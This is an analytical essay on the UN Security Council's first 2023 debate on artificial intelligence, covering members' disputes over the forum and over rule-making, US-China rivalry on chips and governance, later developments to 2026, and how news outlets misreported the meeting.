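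Russia's complaint about duplication was an objection to binding Council rules on AI, which no member proposed on 18 July. Britain had planned no resolution or statement, and most members who wanted rules expected them to come from elsewhere.

Russia could still reply that meetings take up diplomats' time, but this is an argument against new permanent bodies. A morning's briefing added very little work for fifteen governments that already had to be in New York. Natorski describes a paradox in which governments have created many frameworks for AI while only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Every new forum makes this worse for a small country whose three or four diplomats must cover everything the UN does.

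Discussion can also turn into rule-making, which is probably the better reason for Russia to have objected early. When Britain brought climate change to the Council in 2007, China, Russia and others complained that it was the wrong forum. In December 2021 the Council voted on a draft resolution that would have made climate a regular part of its work on conflict. Twelve members voted in favour, and Russia vetoed it. If Russia expected AI to follow the same pattern, it had reason to resist even a harmless first meeting, although the success of its climate veto suggests that it had little to fear.

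UNA-UK's *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* was more critical of Russia's argument. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, called complaints about duplication a common tactic for stifling progress and considered the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to be at a dead end. It was not neutral, since it was campaigning for a treaty on those weapons and wanted Britain to take the matter to the General Assembly. But Polyanskiy's argument does depend on the other forums making progress, because if they do not, a ban on duplication leaves nobody dealing with the problem.

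### How much evidence a discussion needs

The UN Charter does not require Polyanskiy's sequence, in which experts first agree on the risks and the Council comes later if at all, though that sequence sounds prudent. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. Article 39 sets a much higher standard, a determination that a threat to peace, or something worse, already exists, but it applies only when the Council wants to impose sanctions or authorise force.

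The Council held a meeting on AIDS in January 2000, although the disease was not a weapon and its effect on wars was uncertain. Six months later it adopted a resolution on a narrow matter it could act on, training peacekeepers in prevention and offering them voluntary tests. A similarly narrow resolution would suit AI in peacekeeping.

Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates asked members not to wait for a crisis this time, reminding them that governments had created the UN itself only after the Second World War. The risks favour his view, at least for discussion, because discussing a threat that never appears takes only a morning, while a Council that first hears of one during an emergency may make bad decisions quickly.

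However, talking early can do harm if it persuades governments that their rivals are about to turn AI into a weapon. Brazil's warning applies here better than Russia's. The remedy is to discuss specific dangers soberly and let civilian experts speak, rather than wait until everyone agrees.

Polyanskiy's timetable now looks too slow. Three years later the Geneva experts were still working on a text, and AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face. Other members got the early start they wanted, and the Council had discussed AI at three formal meetings by then, but nothing suggests that those meetings helped anyone prevent the attack or respond to it.

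### Speeches by machines

Several delegations made a point by using AI or by not using it. Baeriswyl opened by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot that had told a journalist in Geneva two weeks earlier that thousands of robots like it would soon be "making a difference". She added that her delegation had used AI for a Council debate during Switzerland's presidency in May.

According to the paragraph França Danese had taken from ChatGPT, AI could strengthen "our global security architecture". It listed autonomous weapons, cyberthreats and inequality as challenges, and called for a comprehensive understanding of the risks and opportunities. He admitted it had "conceptual imprecisions", without saying what they were, but thought it showed how sophisticated such tools had become. He used it to ask for humility, saying that even the best researchers could not yet assess the full scale of what was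 coming.

The demonstration worked because the paragraph could have opened almost any speech that morning, though that is due as much to how generic diplomatic speeches are as to ChatGPT's ability. Ironically, the program's text put security first, and a minute later França Danese argued, without noting the contrast, that it was premature to see AI mainly as a security issue.

Polyanskiy's experiment went less well. He had asked an AI program, which he did not name, whether AI threatened international peace and security, and he called the program "the primary source". Its answer began by affirming that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security", though it could also have a positive impact. Three examples followed:

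- **Cybersecurity:** people could use AI to build powerful cyberweapons, automate attacks and get around existing defences.
- **Autonomous weapons:** such systems could decide to use force without direct human involvement, with unpredictable consequences that might make conflicts worse.
- **Disinformation:** people could use AI to make and spread false news, which could undermine trust and add to social and political tension.

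Polyanskiy then concluded that attempts to establish a generic connection between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that artificial intelligence agreed. But when he had asked the program whether there was a threat, it had given a qualified yes with three reasons, so its answer, if it counted at all, supported Britain's position rather than his.

His wording in the Russian version of the UN Security Council's record helps his case a little. He objects to tying AI to such threats "в генерической постановке", or in a generic formulation, and calls the attempt "искусственной", the same word for "artificial" that Russian uses in "artificial intelligence", so the remark was partly a pun. The most charitable reading is that he accepted the dangers of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation but denied that they formed a single subject called AI and security. Each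 would be a separate problem for separate experts, and the Council would have no reason to discuss them together.

That is a respectable position, and two of the three examples match the forums he went on to name. Disinformation does not clearly belong in either forum, although diplomats sometimes raised it in the Open-ended Working Group. The position also leaves out what the three dangers have in common. The same general-purpose model can write malicious code and false news, so its developer's safeguards matter for both, and an expert who sees only one of the problems may miss this.

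Even on this reading, the program's answer did not support him, because its first sentence made the general connection that he rejected. If it had supported him, it would still have been weak evidence, because a chatbot is not an expert source on AI's effects on the world and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer.

Polyanskiy weakened his case further when he accused American intelligence agencies of manipulating technology companies' algorithms and said that Meta had allowed calls for killing Russians on its platforms. He told the Council that discussing this was just as important as discussing Britain's concerns. Whether or not the accusations were true, he was asking the Council to discuss the use of AI in a conflict.

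The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out most of this. It attributes the program's warnings about autonomous weapons and disinformation to Polyanskiy himself and omits his doubts about the Council as a forum. It also omits França Danese's ChatGPT paragraph and his argument for the General Assembly. Someone who read only the summary would think that Russia had come to warn the Council about AI.

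Manuel Gonçalves of Mozambique began by declaring that only humans had made his speech. He called this disclosure important because it revealed people's anxiety about machines taking over tasks that had always been human. França Danese had shown that listeners could not tell human writing from a machine's, so the Council had to trust both men's accounts of how their speeches were written.

### The dispute since 2023

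Russia has since added Brazil's argument to its own. At the Council's second formal meeting on AI, in December 2024, Vasily Nebenzia said that the Council was not "the appropriate platform" because AI was a global issue and it would be wrong to limit discussion to fifteen members. According to the meeting's UN record, he also pointed out that the Summit of the Future had outlined how the UN would deal with AI without giving the Council a role.

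Russia's appeal to inclusiveness is hard to take at face value. That autumn, 165 states voted for the resolution on military AI in a General Assembly committee, and Russia was the only Council member to vote against it, according to Security Council Report. Russia said the text could fragment existing work, particularly the Geneva talks. It had made nearly the same argument against discussing AI in the Council, so it seems to have preferred Geneva, where it could block an agreement, to any forum where it could not.

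Nebenzia acknowledged that the Geneva experts had not agreed even on basic terms, and concluded that it was premature to discuss rules for weapons that use AI or to move the subject elsewhere. The lack of agreement could equally be a reason for other forums to try. The UN's scientific panel and annual Dialogue cannot do so, since neither may deal with military AI.

Other members wanted the Council to do more. France suggested that it include AI in its work on peacekeeping and use the technology to monitor sanctions. Guyana asked it to pay attention to how governments regulate AI. In October 2024 the Council had already adopted a Swiss-drafted statement promising to consider scientific advances more systematically, as Security Council Report recounts. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, so Russia must have accepted this one. To keep the promise, one participant at an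 informal meeting in April 2025 proposed that the whole Council periodically review the threats from new technologies, as some of its committees had at times been required to do.

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked in September 2025 for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security. She also wanted the Council to consider AI when it discusses protecting civilians and aid workers. These requests are modest and would not take rule-making away from anyone. Her speech appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Council's third formal meeting on AI.

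The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, was more ambitious, telling the same meeting that the Council had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons and must now rise "to govern the age of AI". Ghana had warned against something like this in 2023. Mitsotakis did not explain how the Council would govern AI when five of its members hold vetoes.

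## China, the United States and others on who should set the rules

Nearly all fifteen members wanted some kind of rules for AI, whatever they thought of the Council as a forum. They disagreed about whether the rules should be binding and which countries should write them. Neither China nor the United States criticised the other by name, but each condemned behaviour it evidently associated with the other.

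### China's five principles

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Zhang Jun set out five principles for governing AI:

1. Ethics should come first, and AI should serve people.
2. AI should remain safe and controllable, and leading companies should make clear who is responsible for it.
3. Developing countries should have equal access to AI and more power over decisions about it.
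4. Countries should keep scientific exchange open and oppose exclusive clubs and "decoupling", the deliberate cutting of economic ties.
5. Countries should use AI peacefully and should not seek military hegemony with it.

Hardly any government would object to these as headings, but Zhang attached a contentious condition to the first one. He said countries should be able to govern AI according to their "own national conditions", including their stage of development and their social and cultural characteristics. The condition is partly common sense, since a country with no AI developers has little use for a law on training large models, but it would also let a government decide that its social characteristics required censorship.

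Five days before the debate, China published binding rules for generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. Among other things, they require that the output reflect "core socialist values". China therefore regulated chatbots more strictly at home in July 2023 than the United States did. But internationally, Zhang asked only for "guiding principles" agreed by consensus.

He wanted every country to take part and the UN to coordinate the work, and he cited a Chinese policy paper from February 2023 that supported an international mechanism with universal participation. This is consistent with his condition about national circumstances, because a universal body would limit governments very little if each country applied the body's principles in its own way.

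### Small clubs and computer chips

Zhang spoke most sharply under his third principle, saying that "certain developed countries" were seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs", maliciously obstructing other countries' development and creating artificial barriers. He named no country or product, but he probably meant mainly the export controls that the United States had imposed on 7 October 2022.

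Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results. Under the American rules, sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded set limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The A100, then the standard AI chip of the American company Nvidia, exceeded both. The rules also applied to many chips that foreign factories made with American technology. They restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The American government said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its army, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights.

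Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of the chip that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, which kept it below the second threshold. In October 2023, the United States extended its restrictions to cover such chips.

The remark about clubs probably also referred to the American controls on chips, which the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to support with export restrictions of their own. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that chip factories need, so the controls would have been much less effective without them. Japan's restrictions took effect on 23 July, five days after its minister, Takei, told the Council that AI would be more trustworthy if a wide range of participants helped write the rules. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a briefing from 2026, reports that China still describes the American controls as an attempt to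 maintain technological hegemony, the term Zhang used.

Zhang had a point, because the controls do hold back Chinese companies and universities that have nothing to do with the army. But the army can use the same chips, and American officials can't easily tell who will end up with a shipment. China was also using export controls itself. On 3 July it had announced that companies would need licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

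He also presented the complaint as one that developing countries shared. The 2022 controls were aimed at China, though, and Mozambique could not build advanced AI because it lacked money, electricity and trained people.

### American guidelines

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who spoke right after Zhang, described an approach that relied on companies' cooperation. President Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May to remind them that they were responsible for making their systems safe. A government standards institute had published voluntary guidelines for managing AI's risks, and the White House had issued a "blueprint for an AI bill of rights", a list of principles without legal force. Three days after the Council's meeting, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release.

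Voluntary promises were quicker than legislation, since Congress had passed no general AI law and showed no sign of passing one. But a company can abandon a promise when a competitor gets ahead.

In one much firmer sentence, DeLaurentis said that "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". This contradicts the idea that each country may govern AI entirely according to its own conditions, although he had prepared the statement in advance and was not replying to Zhang. The sentence would need work to serve as a rule, because police who use AI to find a kidnapper are constraining somebody, and DeLaurentis did not suggest who would judge where legitimate law enforcement ends. It also applies only to governments, so a company that used AI to manipulate its customers would not violate it.

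### Russia and national sovereignty

Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia wanted governments rather than companies to take the lead, each in its own territory. He said that any code the industry wrote for itself should comply with the law of the country where the company operated. Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and considered it unacceptable for anyone to impose rules beyond their own borders. He added that universal agreements were possible only through dialogue among sovereign equals that considered "all the legitimate interests" of the participants.

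He did not say whose rules Russia thought reached too far. The American chip controls would qualify, since they cover products made in other countries. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, might also qualify, since it applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe. But most countries import AI, so their governments can do little about it if they regulate only domestic companies. Russia expects foreign platforms to obey Russian law when they serve Russian users.

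Polyanskiy then made a series of accusations against the West:

- American intelligence agencies interfered in large technology companies, influenced which posts their algorithms removed, and tracked users through features built into hardware and software.
- Western governments let AI ignore hate speech that suited their politics, as when Meta permitted calls for killing Russians.
- Social networks and their "handlers" in the intelligence services taught algorithms to spread disinformation and block inconvenient truths.

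He offered the Council no evidence for these charges, though some have a factual background. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that an American intelligence agency obtained users' data from large internet companies. In March 2022 Meta temporarily allowed users in Ukraine and some nearby countries to call for violence against the invading Russian forces, and soon narrowed the exception. Neither fact is evidence that intelligence officers decide what an algorithm blocks. Polyanskiy recommended that states take the lead, but the Russian state had also controlled what people could read. In March 2022 it blocked Facebook and made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army.

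### Britain, Japan and Europe

James Cleverly called Britain's four principles for AI "irreducible". "Open" meant that AI should support freedom and democracy, and "responsible" that it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights. "Secure" meant safe and predictable by design, with protection for property, privacy and national security. "Resilient" meant that the public should be able to trust AI and that critical systems should be protected. China could easily have accepted the last two, but the first would exclude it from any group that took its commitment to democracy seriously. Britain nevertheless wanted "the widest coalition" and later invited China to its summit.

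Takei's position was close to Cleverly's. He said AI should respect democratic values and should not be "a tool for rulers". He promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that year in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Nicolas de Rivière mentioned a global partnership on AI that France had helped launch in 2020, and said France was working on rules in the European Union and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members. Malta's Vanessa Frazier cited the EU's AI Act and an ethical framework that her country had been developing since 2019.

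Unlike the Japanese project, the European ones would produce law. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on riskier systems, while the Council of Europe was drafting a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. France and Malta rightly saw these as compatible with work at the UN. A small group can finish a text years before 193 countries could. But companies that adapt their products to a large market often sell the same version elsewhere, so Ghana may end up with products built to rules it had no part in writing.

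### Binding rules, light rules and a fair share

Ecuador's Hernán Pérez Loose was the clearest supporter of international law on AI. He said ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient" and asked for a legally binding framework, though he did not say what it should require or who would enforce it.

Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates wanted states to agree on common rules "before it is too late", including ways to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and false information. He also warned that rigid rules could hamper innovation and said that emerging countries needed "agile regulation". The two requests are compatible if the rules are few and address serious dangers. Sharaf spoke on behalf of emerging countries, but the UAE was rich and had begun developing AI itself. A research institute in Abu Dhabi had released a large language model, Falcon, that spring.

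Poorer members were more concerned about being left out. Mozambique's Manuel Gonçalves noted that data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly distributed, and feared that AI could deepen inequalities and cause conflict. He proposed a global digital pact through which advanced countries would share technological knowledge. Gabon's representative said that local communities had to make the technology their own, or its benefits would disappear when a peacekeeping mission left. Ghana cared more about having a share in decisions, so it did not want to leave the rules to the Council.

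Polyanskiy gave the most figures on this inequality. He said that 89% of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25% in low-income countries. A smartphone cost more than 40% of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, he said, and African users paid more than three times the global average for mobile data. These are good reasons to make phones and networks cheaper, but his proposals, national regulation and no supranational body, would not do that.

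Zhang asked for developing countries to have a share in both the technology and the decisions about it, but neither he nor anyone else offered money for either that morning. A country can get one without the other. A student in Maputo can use a free chatbot even though her government has no say over how the developer trains it, and her government can vote on a text in the General Assembly without gaining any computers.

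### Two questions that divided the members

The members' positions can be sorted by what legal force they wanted for general AI rules and by whom they relied on to write them:

| | Every country takes part | Smaller groups take the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Ecuador, Gabon, Mozambique | France, Malta |
| Voluntary rules, or legal force left open | Albania, Brazil, China, Ghana, Russia, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | Japan, United Kingdom, United States |

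Some of these placements are approximate. Gabon wanted a UN framework but did not call it "binding", and Mozambique supported a treaty only if there was evidence of existential risk. France, Japan and Malta also wanted a role for the UN. Albania wanted national and international safeguards but did not say who should draft the international ones.

China and Ecuador agreed that every country should have a say in how AI is governed, but Ecuador wanted binding law and China wanted principles. France also accepted binding rules, and was writing them mostly with other European countries. Neither China nor the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, asked for general rules that would bind it, but they disagreed about which countries they wanted to work with.

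### From Bletchley to rival organisations

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting both China and the United States to sign was a diplomatic success for Britain, even though the text created no obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of mostly allied governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models.

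Eight of the Council's fifteen members signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name. Albania, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Mozambique and Russia did not, although the EU's signature in a sense covered Malta. The UN's advisory body later found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in any of seven major AI initiatives, including Bletchley. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats the figure.

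For a while China and the United States seemed to be moving closer at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese one on helping developing countries to use it. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and neither resolution was binding. That September the United States and Britain, which had promoted voluntary rules in the Security Council, signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, as did the EU. Japan, which had also promoted voluntary rules, signed in February 2025. The treaty is binding on countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and gives governments considerable choice in how they apply it to private companies.

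The American position then changed under a new government. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris, which China and France signed. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Its refusal was a step away from the "global unity on essential principles" that Cleverly had called for, though Britain continued to support the UN's scientific panel.

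Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, went further in February 2026, saying that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, which is close to what Zhang had said about national conditions. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Kratsios had earlier called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and that the US government's AI plan included countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

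In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, used nearly the same language as Polyanskiy. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), though he remained open to working with allies on particular security threats. Unlike Polyanskiy, who wanted states to direct companies, Helberg wanted states not to hinder them. Later that month he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which asked governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

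President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Guterres had asked the leading AI countries earlier that day to share information about safety risks and had called for a multilateral framework to manage them. The United States has therefore moved furthest of the fifteen since 2023. It still prefers voluntary rules for its companies, but it no longer shares DeLaurentis's willingness to discuss them through the UN. "Local" governance also has exceptions when American security is involved, as when the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models that June.

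China has kept most of its 2023 position and created institutions based on it. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that again opposed exclusive groups and supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. In September 2026, the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* still described China as not opposed to international oversight in a UN framework.

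But the organisation China founded, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is independent of the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted that a year passed before any country formally announced it would join. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote both cooperation and global governance. Guterres attended and called it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

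The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists the members of both groups. Of the Council's 2023 members, Brazil, Mozambique and Russia joined China's organisation, while Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates joined the American group, as did the European Union. Ghana and Gabon are founding members of neither. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and an Indonesian minister said that the two were "not necessarily at odds".

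Zhang's complaint about small clubs is harder for China to make now that it leads a group about as large as the Bletchley summit. China can answer that its organisation is open to any state, whereas the United States chooses its partners. Starr reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and wider access to an AI weather-warning system. That is more than any member offered in 2023, though it is modest when spread over so many countries.

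Experts disagreed about the organisation's purpose in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argued that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism", which Zhang had also used in the Council, to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thought the organisation mostly grouped together projects that China was already running with individual countries, and noted that little was known about its funding. Her description fits the evidence so far better than his. She also suggested that changeable American policy on access to AI models made China look like the steadier partner.

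Russia has changed its tactics more than its principles. In 2023 Polyanskiy wanted experts to talk for years before governments acted. In late November 2026 Russia asked a General Assembly committee to affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the proposal, and a Russian diplomat said that the supporters wanted a digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations. As with its vote for the scientific panel, Russia was supporting a UN role without oversight powers.

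The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. The vote is a poor measure of who wants the UN involved in AI. Japan and Switzerland, which had supported a UN role in 2023, voted against the draft, and the EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had begun. Zambia, a founding member of China's organisation, abstained because nobody had secured the money that poor countries would need to take a meaningful part in the UN's next AI dialogue.

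## How the meeting was reported and judged

News agencies reported the meeting within hours. They mostly quoted the speakers accurately, but some reports made Clark, Guterres or the Council's members sound bolder or more united than they do in the verbatim record. Campaigners and researchers who commented afterwards mainly complained about what the speakers had left out.

### Clark and the technology companies

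The Associated Press report published on ClickOrlando opens by attributing to Clark the view that the few companies leading the race to sell AI "can't be trusted to guarantee the safety" of their systems. The agency put only "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" in quotation marks, so the remark about trust is a paraphrase. A similar phrase in the headline makes the paraphrase easy to mistake for Clark's own words. According to the record, he said that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors".

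The paraphrase changes his emphasis. Clark was discussing who should direct AI development, and "solely" leaves companies with a large part in it. He also expected them to earn the world's trust once reliable tests existed. But the agency's claim has a basis in what he said. He said that nobody had agreed on how to test the most advanced systems and that developers did not understand them, and it follows that no company could guarantee their safety. The rest of the report explains his testing proposal well.

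VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted in full the sentence containing "solely". The Indian magazine Down To Earth, in *We cannot leave AI safety in hands of tech giants* (2023), closely followed the Associated Press and wrote that the companies "can't be entrusted" with safety. It also dated the meeting to 19 July, a day late.

*Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* (2023), published by the Canadian research institute IISD, attributes a long quoted sentence about AI's benefits and threats to Clark. In the meeting record, he makes the same points in three sentences with different wording, so the quotation preserves his meaning but not his exact words.

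### Zhang's horse

Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) began with China's warning that AI should not become a "runaway horse". In the official English record, Zhang Jun warned against the technology "running away from us like a wild horse". Zhang spoke in Chinese, so reporters listening in English heard an interpreter, and UN translators prepared the record separately. He probably used a common Chinese idiom about a wild horse that has slipped its reins, in which case both translations are fair.

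The same thing happened to Hernán Pérez Loose of Ecuador, who spoke in Spanish. In the United Nations' summary he called the use of robots in war a challenge that the Council "ignores at its peril", while in the record it is one the Council "cannot neglect". The summary makes him sound more threatening. A single English word is weak evidence of either man's position.

Reuters' selection from Zhang's speech matters more than its translation of his horse metaphor. The version Global News published as *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) put his warning beside the American one against using AI to censor or repress people, but left out his attack on "certain developed countries" and their "exclusive small clubs". Readers therefore missed the sharpest disagreement between China and the United States that morning.

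Chinese state media also concentrated on Zhang. CGTN's *China backs UN to build guiding principles for AI* (2023) and China Daily's *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (Minlu Zhang, 2023) both presented him as a supporter of the UN, but The New York Times wrote that he had "pushed back against the creation of a set of global laws".

Each description has some basis, because Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate guiding principles and countries to govern AI according to their own conditions. But he did not argue against global laws. The newspaper also reported him as saying that international regulatory bodies must be flexible, but he had not mentioned such bodies.

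*UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, also opened with Zhang. Its headline is odd, because Zhang had spoken of balancing scientific development against security. Only Clark asked the Council for a "balance of power", and he meant one between AI's developers and the world's citizens.

### The New York Times and the "watchdog"

The New York Times article, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted, contains the most serious departures from the meeting record. The article said Guterres wanted a UN watchdog to "regulate, monitor and enforce" rules on AI, much as other agencies oversee aviation, climate and nuclear energy.

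Guterres mentioned monitoring but did not use the words "watchdog" or "enforce". He welcomed a body that would help states "establish and administer" mechanisms they had agreed on. The reporter may have inferred enforcement from his nuclear example, but even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish states that break the rules and instead reports them to the Security Council.

The article also said that most diplomats had endorsed "a global governing mechanism and a set of international rules". Nearly every member did want some rules, but none referred to the body Guterres had described. Glenn also overstated the agreement when he wrote that all but Russia seemed to want the UN to provide the framework for governing AI, since Britain and the United States had mainly promoted their own initiatives and those of smaller groups.

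The newspaper reported that Guterres wanted an agreement by 2026 "banning the use of AI in automated weapons of war". He had asked for a much narrower ban, on weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. The ban as reported would also cover an air-defence system that uses AI under an officer's control.

According to the article, the use of autonomous weapons for assassinations "was also brought up". It gives the example of a satellite-controlled robot that it says Israel sent to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist killed in November 2020. The verbatim record does not mention Fakhrizadeh, Israel, Iran or any assassination.

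The newspaper may not have made a mistake, because the record covers only what people said in the meeting, and a diplomat may have raised the killing in an interview or in the corridor. But the article did not name a speaker, and a reader would naturally assume that somebody had said it to the Council. Citing the killing as part of the debate would require better evidence.

The killing is also a poor example of an autonomous weapon. The New York Times itself had reported in 2021 that a distant operator fired the gun by satellite link, while software corrected the aim for the signal delay and the recoil.

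### Whose speeches reached the public

The reports left out what most Council members said. The table lists the speakers each report quoted or paraphrased. Where an outlet reprinted an agency or newspaper report, the table relies on the reprinted text. The last row covers a five-minute film by the UN's own video service, *UN / Artificial Intelligence Peace and Security* (2023).

| Report | Invited speakers | Council members |
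|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, on ClickOrlando | Guterres, Clark, Zeng | United Kingdom |
| Reuters, on Global News | Guterres | United Kingdom, China, United States, Russia |
| New York Times, in Deccan Herald | Guterres, Clark | United Kingdom, China, Russia |
| VOA | Guterres, Clark, Zeng | United Kingdom, United Arab Emirates, China, United States |
| United Nations video | Guterres | United Kingdom, Mozambique, China, United States |

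Nine of the Council's fifteen members appear in none of the five reports: Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, France, Gabon, Ghana, Japan, Malta and Switzerland. Readers therefore did not learn that Brazil preferred to hold this discussion in the General Assembly, or that Ecuador wanted binding law. Newspapers in India and Pakistan reprinted American and British reports, so even there readers learned little about the views of other developing countries.

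Six of the ten clips in the UN's video are of Guterres, and none are of Clark, Zeng or Russia's representative. The video's transcript misquotes Manuel Gonçalves of Mozambique as promoting a "global digital market". He had asked for a global digital pact, under which advanced countries would share their knowledge, and a market might well discourage such sharing.

Other mistakes were simpler. Arab News' *UN Security council warns of 'very serious consequences'* (2023) and *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, both said that the Council had met in London, though it met in New York. Arab News had filed its story from London, which may explain its error. ClickOrlando's copy of the Associated Press report carries the dateline "Tanzania", whereas another reprint correctly has "United Nations". A photo caption in Philippine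 News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* credited the Council's "leaders" with the view that AI should not replace human decision-making. Several members wanted human control, but the wording was Zeng's.

Two outlets used AI in their coverage of the debate. For *A Proposed UN Body to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Deen (2023) asked a chatbot about Guterres's proposal and quoted no other reaction to it. The chatbot's answer described the idea as "an interesting concept" and listed five things such a body might do. The answer also stated that the chatbot's information ended in September 2021, so it could not cover which governments wanted the body or who had spoken that day.

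Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023) is an account of the debate generated by DiploGPT, a system built by the Diplo Foundation. Switzerland later sponsored machine-written reports on ten Council meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024, including this one. The report on this meeting, Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, carries a warning that it may contain errors or omissions.

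### Campaigners and experts

The charity UNA-UK judged the meeting mainly by whether it would help restrict autonomous weapons. It hoped Britain was becoming open to new approaches, and asked the government to take the subject to the General Assembly that autumn. Earlier in July, Barbara Woodward had told the charity's Ben Donaldson that autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons were the "two big areas of concern". At the meeting, James Cleverly gave them very little attention, coming closest in a single sentence about "accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield". UNA-UK promised to find out what had happened.

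The complaint is fair, though Woodward may have been describing the whole meeting rather than Britain's own statement. Guterres and most members did discuss autonomous weapons. Britain did little of what the charity had hoped. Austria, with 25 co-sponsors, brought the General Assembly its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, according to Natorski, and Britain voted for it. UNA-UK had also wanted the government to use its AI safety summit to build support for action, but the summit's declaration did not mention autonomous weapons.

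Later events gave more support to UNA-UK's suspicion that Russia complained about duplication in order to delay. Russia had told the Council to leave autonomous weapons to the experts in Geneva, and in November 2026 it helped to weaken the mandate those experts received. Guterres was still asking for a ban that summer. Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* quotes him as saying that the decision to take life "must remain forever human". The article also mentions a roboticist who thinks machines would choose targets more carefully than frightened soldiers do.

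Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of AI, preferred a narrower goal. According to The OWP, he told the BBC after the meeting that governments should concentrate on keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was a good judgment of what governments might accept, since China and the United States affirmed part of that principle sixteen months later, while negotiations on the autonomous weapons treaty have not begun.

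Rebecca Willett, who directs AI work at the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute, said in the New York Times article that AI systems were not entirely autonomous and that the people who design them must be accountable. She wanted "real enforceable regulation", so that a company in one country could not destroy another country without breaking international agreements. But such agreements mostly bind governments, so her proposal would work only if each government made its own companies comply.

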